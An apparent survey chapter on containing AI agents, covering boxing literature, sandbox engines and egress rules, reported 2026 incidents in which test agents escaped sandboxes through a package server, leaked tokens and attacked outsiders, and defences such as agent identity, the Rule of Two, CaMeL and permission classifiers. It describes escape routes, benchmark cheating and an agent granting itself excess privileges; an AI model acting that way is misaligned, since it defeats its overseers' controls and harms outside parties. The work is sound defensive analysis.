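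Including humans in the system is sensible, since people can open a container. Defining an agent as either autonomous or not is less helpful, because an agent may be allowed to read email freely but need approval to send it. The vocabulary also defines defence as always a response, and pre-emptive defence as an attack, although a container has to be in place before the AI does anything wrong. Pittman and Soboleski left testing and refining their scheme for later.

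Pittman and Soboleski also argued that writers on containment imagine AI as too human, assume it will be hostile, and treat the outcome as a contest that only one side can win. This is partly right, as Babcock and colleagues do start from an AI that seeks resources and resists control. But they explain that a container built for this case should also work in easier ones. Pittman and Soboleski also claimed that the literature prefers to delay or ban AI, which is unfair to two papers whose purpose is to let developers test it.

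Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) argue in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* that containment mechanisms are "stovepiped", meaning that each works separately and shares no information with the others, so an AI could find gaps between them. They support this by comparison with attacks on voice assistants and image classifiers but do not test any container, so the paper shows only that the problem is plausible.

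Developers can heed this criticism and still use dissimilar barriers that fail independently, by sending the alarms from all of them to the same people. OpenAI's response in 2026 was stovepiped because what some of its staff had seen did not reach the leaders who could have delayed restarting the tests.

### Persuasion, usefulness and borrowed time

The most common objection to containment is that an AI can persuade people to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that in informal role-plays, the person playing the AI persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often. Babcock and colleagues add that people might also open a container by accident. For example, an AI's message could reach somebody who doesn't understand why plugging in a particular device is dangerous. An employee could also release the AI on principle, without being persuaded by it.

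Narrow channels are a good defence against persuasion, and a rule that no one person can open the container would help against a determined employee. Neither defence can stop an AI from affecting the world, because people build it to use its answers, and acting on those answers has effects. The only container that prevents every effect is one whose output nobody uses. A container can still reduce the number of possible effects and give people time to examine them. Whether that is enough depends on how easily they can check an answer. Checking is easier for a drug, which a laboratory can test, than for an economic policy, which a government can't test at full scale without adopting it.

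Supporters of containment mostly accept these objections. Babcock and colleagues write that containment is "not a long-term solution". They see it as a tool for testing AIs until developers can build ones that share human values and accept correction, which they think is unlikely to happen on the first try. Yampolskiy also thinks secure long-term confinement is unlikely, and hopes only to give researchers a little more time. Later work on computability showed that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will cause harm, which is another reason for modest aims.

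This reply is a convincing defence of containment for early tests, since researchers are better off discovering that a system is dangerous while it is contained. It is less convincing for the decision to release a system, because good behaviour in a container may not continue outside it. Isolation can also make tests less informative, because some abilities show only when an AI has realistic access. This is partly why AISI gave its agents internet access. Delay also helps only if researchers use the extra time well and their competitors don't use it to overtake them.

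### The 2016 assumptions and today's agents

In the early papers, developers were to contain an AI first and use it later. Agents now do useful work while they are contained, and much of that work requires contact with the outside world.

| Assumption in the early papers | How people use agents in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The AI runs in a laboratory, on computers with no internet connection | Many agents browse the web, send email and use other companies' services |
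| A few screened and trained people deal with it | Agents exchange messages with customers and strangers |
| Researchers control everything it can learn from | Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and some agents look things up online |
| Its output consists of answers that people can examine | A tool call can take effect before anybody reads it |

Babcock and colleagues believed that hiding details of the container was more practical for AI than in ordinary computer security, because researchers choose what the AI learns from. Researchers have since lost that control over information. OpenAI's agents, for example, had read about their own test. Developers should now assume that an agent knows how common sandboxes and tests work.

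An agent with a shell also has a far wider output channel than any oracle. One short command can delete a database, so the number of bits an agent outputs is a poor measure of the damage it could do. A list of permitted actions is the sensible equivalent of an oracle's list of permitted answers, but it is harder to write because the effect of an action depends on the system that receives it.

Some of the older ideas fit the recent incidents well. Lampson's rule about calls to other programs would have required OpenAI either to confine the package server as strictly as the agents or to have good reason to trust it. The server was also a storage channel, since one agent could leave a note there for another. Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory would have been relevant at AISI, where later agents found online accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Armstrong and O'Rourke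 warned about two oracles combining their answers, a very simple version of what happened when 1,200 agents shared solutions on OpenAI's message board.

Under the 2017 guidelines, OpenAI's sandboxes were light containment, which is meant mainly for developers who don't yet expect a dangerous system, but OpenAI was using them for hacking tests. Medium containment would have added live supervision by people who had practised for an emergency. A drill might have prepared the on-call staff to stop the test in June.

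## Sandboxes and network limits in use now

The two basic limits on an agent that runs code are a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can do to the computer it runs on, and network rules, which restrict what it can reach from there. OpenAI's test agents ran in containers, a common and convenient kind of sandbox, and were allowed to reach only a few internal services over the network, but they got past both limits in July 2026.

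### What the agent shares with the host

A sandbox runs on a computer called the host. The host's most sensitive part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. To open a file, for example, a program sends the kernel a request called a system call. A flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls may let the program take over the whole host. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls.

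A container is an ordinary program to which the host's kernel shows only some of the machine's files, processes and network connections. Containers run at nearly full speed and start almost at once, and most developers already use them to package software. But when an agent in a container runs a script that opens a spreadsheet, the request goes straight to the host's kernel, so the operator has to trust the entire kernel. The operator also has to set up the container correctly. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that on SandboxEscapeBench, a test released in March 2026, advanced models could reliably break out of containers with common configuration mistakes. AISI ran each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that got out still could not reach any real system.

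gVisor, a sandbox developed at Google, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This "user-space kernel" is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel. It handles most system calls itself and uses only a limited set of the host kernel's functions. The detour slows down software that makes many system calls, for example to open thousands of small files, and a program that needs an unusual kernel feature may not run at all. The operator has to trust gVisor's code and the part of the host kernel that gVisor uses.

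A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel. The script's request goes to this guest kernel, which reads the spreadsheet from a virtual disk. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, supplies the disk and a few other simple devices, while the processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. An agent that takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine and normally needs a flaw in the monitor to get out. Each microVM uses extra memory for its kernel and takes a little longer to start than a container. It also needs hardware support that some rented servers lack, and sharing files with the host is more awkward. The operator must trust the monitor, the processor and the host kernel's support for virtual machines.

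A full virtual machine has the same boundary as a microVM, but its monitor imitates an entire computer, often including graphics, sound and USB ports. It can run almost any operating system, which suits an agent that has to work in desktop programs. It starts more slowly and uses more memory than a microVM, and it is not necessarily safer, because every imitated device adds code that the operator has to trust.

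### Protecting the host and protecting everyone else

All four kinds of sandbox protect the host, but none protects outsiders if the agent has an open internet connection. In AISI's test, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems but did not protect the people the agents contacted online. No agent tried to break out, so the incident provides little evidence that the sandbox was strong.

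*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on Macs that treats the two kinds of protection separately. The "south boundary", between the sandbox and the host, protects the developer's computer from malware and file deletion. The "north boundary", between the sandbox and all other machines, protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects other people from the agent.

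SideKernel runs the agent in a microVM and is designed on the assumption that the agent is hostile and has full control of everything inside. The design is the same whether a planted instruction or the model's own error made the agent dangerous.

Suppose a developer shares one folder with the sandbox, containing a shop's website and its customer list, and keeps tax returns elsewhere on the same Mac. The agent can damage the website because it needs permission to edit that folder. It can't touch the tax returns unless it escapes from the microVM. The south boundary doesn't stop the agent from sending the customer list to a stranger or attacking another company's server. The north boundary is meant to prevent that, but it is harder to keep closed because the agent may need to download software or contact a model that runs elsewhere. Prasakis writes that SideKernel's controls address both boundaries,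 "though not equally".

Prasakis surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own network, his university and a start-up community in Zurich, and calls the results anecdotal. Respondents reported obstacles that included the effort of setting up a sandbox and sharing files with it.

He then compared SideKernel with similar products on 23 yes-or-no tests of features related to these complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes scored highest. Prasakis developed one of the two and also chose the tests, although he tried to limit bias by fixing the criteria in advance. The tests checked whether features existed, and no agent tried to escape, so the comparison measures convenience. Convenience still affects security, because people turn off restrictions that get in their way.

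### When a permitted service is the way out

Egress control limits which outside addresses a sandbox can reach. The strictest rule blocks every address, while a looser one, an allow list, permits only named destinations. The firewall that enforces the rule should be outside the sandbox, because an agent that gained administrator rights inside could otherwise switch it off. Operators also have to check that the rule is working. InfoQ (2026) reports that misconfigured outbound routing let Claude models reach the internet in six runs during Anthropic's tests.

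OpenAI used a firewall to keep its agents off the internet and an internal package server to fetch the software they needed from outside. OpenAI reports that on 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its test sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The outbound controls blocked the connection, and the agent then exploited the package server to get past them.

A firewall that checks each connection separately has difficulty blocking this kind of escape. The agent was allowed to contact the package server, and the package server was allowed to contact the internet, so together these connections gave the agent the internet access that the rules were meant to deny. This is the confused deputy problem, which also lets an attacker use an agent's access rights.

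One remedy is to fill the package server with approved software in advance and cut it off from the internet. Staff then have to add every new package, which slows research. Repairing flaws one at a time is less reliable. OpenAI repaired the server after the June break-in, but agents found another flaw within days. Willison pointed out that the release notes from JFrog, the server's maker, later listed eight separate flaws credited to OpenAI.

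A permitted service can also be dangerous when it works as designed. OpenAI gave some agents a web cache so that they could read internet pages under central control. On 26 May, agents also used it to publish, creating a repository on Hugging Face with login tokens that other people had exposed.

An allow list based only on addresses would have the same weakness. An operator whose agents need to download tools would naturally allow GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but users also upload code there. AISI's agent used GitHub to propose its malicious change. To permit only downloads, the operator has to inspect the requests themselves, which takes more work than checking their destinations.

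Narrow allow lists can still be effective. Crosley reports in a blog post, *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, that an allow list kept the agents out of Hugging Face's production database even after they had broken into other parts of the company's systems.

### Five products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products on the same Linux server, using default settings. Each product is built around an engine, the software that isolates the code. The researchers repeatedly ran a small data-analysis program in each sandbox and counted how many kinds of system call reached the host's kernel. They ran 28 checks for host information that code inside the sandbox could read. They also looked up the engine flaws published in the two years to May 2026 and checked how current each product's engine was.

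| Product and engine | Isolation | Kinds of system call reaching the host | Leaks found in 28 checks | Published engine flaws (possible escapes) | Default engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona (runc) | Container | 62 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |
| gVisor (runsc) | User-space kernel | 41 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| Microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | 0 | Current |
| E2B, self-hosted (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 13 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
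| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 8 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for at least 471 days |

Daytona's container exposed most of the host, including the serial numbers of the server's disks, which could identify the machine. Daytona also runs its containers in a privileged mode, which is the main reason an operator can't add five of the seven standard Linux protections in the study without changing the product's source code.

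The strongest evidence against using containers for hostile code is the number of flaws in the kernel they share. About 3,500 published flaws affected the Linux kernel in the same two years, compared with 11 for all five engines together. Code in a container can try any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. Code inside gVisor can't reach most of these flaws, because few system calls get through to the host. An agent in a microVM could exploit a flaw in the guest kernel, but it would still need a flaw in the monitor to reach the host.

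The pattern is less clear among the better-isolated products. Firecracker's monitor is allowed to use only 55 different system calls, the tightest limit in the comparison, yet both of its published flaws could affect the host. A small attack surface leaves fewer places for dangerous flaws but does not rule them out.

Arrakis let the fewest kinds of system call reach the host, but it exposed the most system features that attackers had used in the past to take over a kernel or escape a container. Of the 14 such features the researchers listed, code inside Arrakis could reach 12, compared with 11 in Daytona, 11 in Microsandbox, 7 in E2B and 5 in gVisor. These counts are hard to compare across types of sandbox because a feature reached inside a microVM usually belongs to the guest's own kernel, so 12 in Arrakis may be less dangerous than 11 in a container.

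The engine version made a large difference. Engine developers usually published a fix on the day they announced a flaw, and gVisor's developers often released fixes months earlier. But companies building products on these engines did not always adopt the new versions. Daytona was up to date, though it had the weakest isolation. Arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, including fixes for two serious flaws, and the self-hosted version of E2B had gone at least 44 days without a fix for a possible escape. A buyer who asks only whether a product uses microVMs would miss these delays.

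Nobody has published a flaw in libkrun, the engine behind Microsandbox, but its developers have no public programme of fuzzing, in which a computer feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore treat this as missing evidence and leave libkrun out of their ranking for published flaws. gVisor has the most thorough public fuzzing of the five engines. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing programs but only checked that they compiled. One of these programs covered the part of the engine where an outside researcher, working by hand, later found a possible escape.

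The researchers give no overall ranking, because users need different things from a sandbox. They did not measure speed or try to escape the sandboxes using unpublished flaws. Their comparison assumes that one operator runs untrusted code on its own machines, so it does not show how well the products keep different customers apart. It also does not cover attacks on the services around a sandbox, such as a package server, through which a company could lose control of its agents even if it had chosen the best engine in the table.

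### Three layers and 1,200 attempts

Defence in depth is meant to cover such gaps, but its value depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a sandbox, a firewall and an automatic shutdown each fail once in 100 attempts to get past them. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same attempt is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that one management server controls all three, and that an agent takes over this server once in 1,000 attempts. All three layers then fail together at least once in 1,000 attempts, which is 1,000 times as often. Each layer could still fail only once in 100 attempts overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

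The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,200 is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board, though the 0.1% is only an illustration. With three independent layers and a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, 1,200 attempts would succeed with a probability of only about 0.12%.

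Real attempts are not independent either. If a sandbox has no flaw that a model can find, every attempt will fail. If it has one and the agents share what they find, a single discovery can allow all of them to escape. Operators also rarely know the chance of success per attempt, so they should not treat such a calculation as a forecast.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that testers run hacking evaluations many thousands of times and that these tests favour models that are persistent and creative in getting around obstacles. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of escaping the sandbox, the chance of at least one escape in 5,000 attempts would be more than 99%. A sandbox that held during a few dozen trial runs could therefore easily fail during the full test.

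### Changes after the incidents

OpenAI required the research workloads in the affected environment to run in microVMs, initially blocked all their outbound traffic, and removed the package server. In the longer term, it plans to put two separate network barriers around high-risk agents, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. Neither the agents nor any service they take over should be able to change these barriers.

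The two barriers give the full benefit of layering only if they are independent. If the same staff account or management software can change both, they may fail together. OpenAI still lets high-risk agents use a cached internet service when a task requires it. This is a reasonable compromise for research, but the service needs especially close testing after what agents did with the web cache in May.

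Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of containment, the configuration of the test environment. It has moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. Under new rules, it also asks outside organisations that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards to limit the sandbox's outside connections to the model itself by default, keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox, and confirm this configuration before every evaluation.

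Under the same rules, testers should first ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then to try to escape. A person closely supervises the trial, which runs with the internet disconnected and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a sensible use of the model's hacking skill, because testers can fix any weakness it finds before the real evaluation. A failed attempt is less informative, because the model may not have tried hard or may have needed more attempts.

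AISI will now require staff to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default. It is also extending to its hacking tests the detailed network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. The institute says it had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It concludes in its incident report that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

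Anthropic and AISI are also checking that each task can be solved within the rules. This removes one reason for an agent to search for a way out of the sandbox, though it doesn't strengthen the sandbox itself.

All three have added monitoring to stop a run sooner. Anthropic's new classifier checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is introducing monitoring designed for the specific test being run, which it did not have in July.

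OpenAI's most important change may be its rule for severe alerts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, on-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding a problem, so the activity should be paused or cleared within about an hour of detection. At Hugging Face, the agents went from one machine to administrator-level control in less than 13 hours. An hour's delay would leave time to intervene, but only if the monitor detects the problem early.

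### Evidence that the changes work

The evidence that the old arrangements failed is stronger than the evidence that the new ones will work. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have caught the July attack, but this does not establish a detection rate for new kinds of behaviour or show whether the new sandboxes can contain an agent.

Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. This is mildly encouraging about Anthropic's earlier internal sandboxes, but it doesn't show how much the new measures add, and the July incidents happened in an outside company's environment.

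Anthropic's earlier security work had the same limitation. In April, the company began a company-wide effort that included blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic writes that this effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The agents had the most freedom in these evaluations.

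*AI Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how to measure containment, argues that a claim to have contained an agent needs a record that the relevant control was active while the agent ran. A policy that forbids internet access is not enough, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed. Better evidence would include the firewall's settings during the run and its log of refused connections. It would also need to cover supporting services, because a log of the agent's own blocked connections might not show traffic that went through a package server.

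Such evidence also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that staff can accidentally open a gap with one change to a system, or with several that seem unrelated. It is therefore developing tools that use its own models to attack its research sandboxes regularly. This should catch ordinary mistakes faster than an annual inspection. But the attacking model could miss the same flaws as the sandbox's designers, so human testers and outside specialists remain useful.

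At the end of August, OpenAI was resuming some research under the new controls, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Crosley reports that a further incident, on 20 September, led OpenAI to pause tool use on its most capable models. The pause suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to stop its agents than it was in June, but it is not evidence that the sandboxes had become harder to escape.

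## Limits on an agent's permissions and data

Suppose a building firm has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices in the firm's email and pays them from its bank account. A microVM would protect the computer the agent runs on, and an allow list could limit its connections to the mail server and the bank. Neither would stop the agent from paying a fraudster, because that payment would use the same connection to the bank as a legitimate one. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a similar problem with email, where a hijacked agent can send out sensitive data through any mail service its sandbox lets it use. If an agent needs real accounts, its operator has to limit what it can do with them.

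### An identity of its own

The quickest way to set up this agent is to give it the password of the firm's bookkeeper, Maria. It could then do everything she can, including changing salaries, and the bank would record the agent's payments as Maria's.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for NIST by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), outlines a better arrangement based on existing identity standards. It proposes that access systems tell agents apart from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and log the agent's actions under its own identity.

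For example, Maria at the building firm might ask the agent to pay the week's invoices. An authorisation server issues the agent a token, a digital pass that the agent shows the bank with each request. The token identifies the agent as acting on Maria's behalf, limits it to existing suppliers and €2,000 per payment, and expires after 15 minutes, so a thief who finds the token an hour later can't use it. The log names both Maria and the agent, and the firm can withdraw the agent's access without locking Maria out.

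Most of the technology for this already exists. OAuth, a widely used standard for authorisation tokens, is part of the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Other standards give running programs a cryptographic identity or automate creating and removing accounts.

Deciding what the token should allow is harder. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions can't be fully predicted when it is deployed. Letting the agent choose its own permissions is a poor solution. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it.

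Permissions can also end when the step that needs them is finished. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent acts by writing small programs. A program can open a folder only within a marked block of its code. The compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that would keep access to the folder after the block ends.

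NIST's work is at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The proposed project would start with agents that organisations run on their own systems and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would have done little for the Australian gym, which had to deal with a stranger's agent.

Verifying an agent's identity also doesn't show why it acts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there. A hijacked agent could still use the building firm's token to overpay an existing supplier by €1,900.

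### Three kinds of access that are dangerous together

An operator can also avoid combinations of access that make an agent worth hijacking. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three, because the attack works by planting an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to send the private data out. GitHub's official server for connecting agents to its site offered all three in one product, since it could read public posts, read private code and publish changes. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route for sending data out, but that they can't do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers.

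Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting files, which can do serious damage even if no data leaves the system.

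The rule permits a research assistant that browses the open web and fills in forms for its user. This agent has A and C, but it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins, so an attacker who plants an instruction on a web page can steal little. The rule forbids an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, can search the whole inbox and sends replies without approval. A spam message could make the assistant forward the inbox to an attacker. Its developer could comply by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or by requiring a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

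This rule is useful because a developer can apply it without knowing what an attack will look like. But it concerns prompt injection, and Meta states that it does not sufficiently protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. A hacking agent with open internet access and no private data would satisfy the rule but could still attack strangers, as agents did in AISI's test.

The rule also creates a problem for the building firm, because anyone can email it an invoice, the agent can see the firm's accounts, and the agent's purpose is to make payments.

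### Designs for tasks that need all three

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents that handle untrusted data. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
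|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
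| Dual LLM | One language model plans and never sees untrusted data, and another reads the data but has no tools | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Falsify the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the search made from the request |

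Each pattern makes the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

Several of the patterns also depend on a strict format for whatever passes from the untrusted side to the trusted side. A yes or no is safe enough, but longer outputs are riskier. One case study suggests limiting the names of software functions taken from untrusted documentation to 30 characters. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a post about the paper, Willison (2025) wondered whether a creative attacker could do damage even with a name that short.

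### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors, presents a system called CaMeL. CaMeL builds on the two-model design that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which somebody may have tampered with. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains this example in detail.

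1. The "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software without AI, runs this program. It fetches the notes but never shows them to the privileged model.
3. The program asks a second, "quarantined" model to find Bob's address in the notes. This model has no tools, and its answer has to be in the form of an email address.
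4. The interpreter attaches tags to the answer, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter trusts it no more than it trusts the notes. Anything the program computes from the address inherits its tags.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, a rule that somebody wrote in advance for that tool. The policy might allow the email only if the recipient is trusted. Otherwise the interpreter can block it or ask the user.

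If the notes contain an instruction to delete files, it has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files. The tags guard against a subtler attack that Willison's original design did not stop. Planted text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and a correct plan would then send the document to the attacker. In CaMeL, the address carries a tag showing that it came from an untrusted source, and the interpreter checks it before sending the document.

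The quarantined model's job is fairly easy, so a small model on the user's computer could do it. The company that supplies the privileged model would then never see the notes.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in a simulated office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. The table gives CaMeL's original results with two models, as quoted by Odersky and colleagues.

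| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: successful attacks | o4-mini-high: tasks completed | o4-mini-high: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 0 of 144 | 62.5% | 1 of 144 |
| Office | 53.8% | 0 of 574 | 81.4% | 0 of 574 |
| Slack | 48.6% | 0 of 105 | 68.6% | 0 of 105 |
| Travel | 1.4% | 0 of 140 | 74.3% | 0 of 140 |

Only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. The two models were about equally secure, but one was much more useful than the other, especially in the travel tasks. We would expect this if security comes mainly from the interpreter and usefulness from the model's skill at writing plans.

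*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tasks are lost because of CaMeL itself by running five models with and without it on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models will probably reduce the loss further.

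But these tests ran without any policies, so they measured the loss from fixing the plan but not the loss from step 5. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The adaptation may account for some of the difference.

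CaMeL fails at tasks mainly because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance so that the model could write code to read it. Some tasks can't be planned this way at all. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email requests, the right steps depend on the untrusted text in that email.

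*Kaer* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when a step fails. The planner receives a description of the failure chosen from a fixed list of conditions, so an attacker can't send the planner arbitrary text. Agents that operate a computer through its screen need much more complex plans, because a lot can change between steps. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average plan for such an agent had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

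### What CaMeL does not protect against

CaMeL stops planted text from adding actions to the plan, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection can still make the quarantined model's answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. At the building firm, a doctored invoice could lead the agent to pay the wrong amount. A policy could require Maria's approval for any amount that comes from an untrusted email, but all the invoices come from outside, so she would have to approve every payment.

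The system also treats the user's request as fully trusted. If a user pastes in text from a hostile website, the privileged model will process it as part of the request. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, also point out that each policy applies to a single action at the moment it happens, so it can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to resolve or escalate an incident before it finishes.

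The tags also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail to track private information when that information affects which steps a program skips. They also note that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound.

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to groups of agents, even if each agent runs CaMeL. When one agent passes a task to another, untrusted data can end up in the request, which the second agent trusts. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this with 949 attack trials for each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran its own copy. None succeeded once the agents sent each other instructions and data through separate channels.

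CaMeL is designed for cases where an agent is hijacked, so it is weaker when the agent itself is the source of the harm. If the privileged model writes a harmful plan, the interpreter will run it unless a policy forbids one of its steps. Odersky and colleagues' system treats the model as a possible attacker. Secret files arrive in a sealed wrapper, and the agent can write programs that process the contents but can't print or send them. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secrets appeared in the agent's output. Without the wrapper, one of the models, MiniMax M2.5, revealed secrets in 8 of 11 trials in which the user asked for them directly or under a pretext. The wrapper protects secrets very well, but it wouldn't stop an agent from making a foolish payment.

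### Trained models and filters

Developers can also train a model to ignore planted instructions, or use a filter to detect them. Both methods are easy to add to an existing agent and leave it free to change its plan as it works. However, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that such defences have no formal guarantees and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. Willison is unimpressed by filters said to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker who can send a hundred different emails needs only one to get through.

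Models have become much harder to fool with known attacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. They caution that the zero may only reflect which attacks the benchmark includes. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models that ran with an additional automated check. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so this test is also weak evidence of how the current models would hold up against an attacker who studies them.

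A well-trained model may be enough for an agent that sorts a reading list, because CaMeL would make it fail many tasks while preventing little harm. For an agent that moves money or handles medical records, protection that doesn't depend on how cleverly an attacker writes is usually worth some failed tasks.

### Asking a person

Meta's rule and CaMeL's policies both rely on human approval when an action looks risky, but Microsoft's testers exploited approval more consistently than any other weakness. The main difficulty is approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who have to click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Experts also have lapses of attention. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

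Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. While each tester worked on coding tasks, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which judges each action before it runs, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

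The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, just 6 more than the classifier alone, and 110 would have got through.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But low stakes don't easily explain why the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

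The classifier has the same weaknesses as other filters. Even after Anthropic had improved it, it missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had devised to defeat it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

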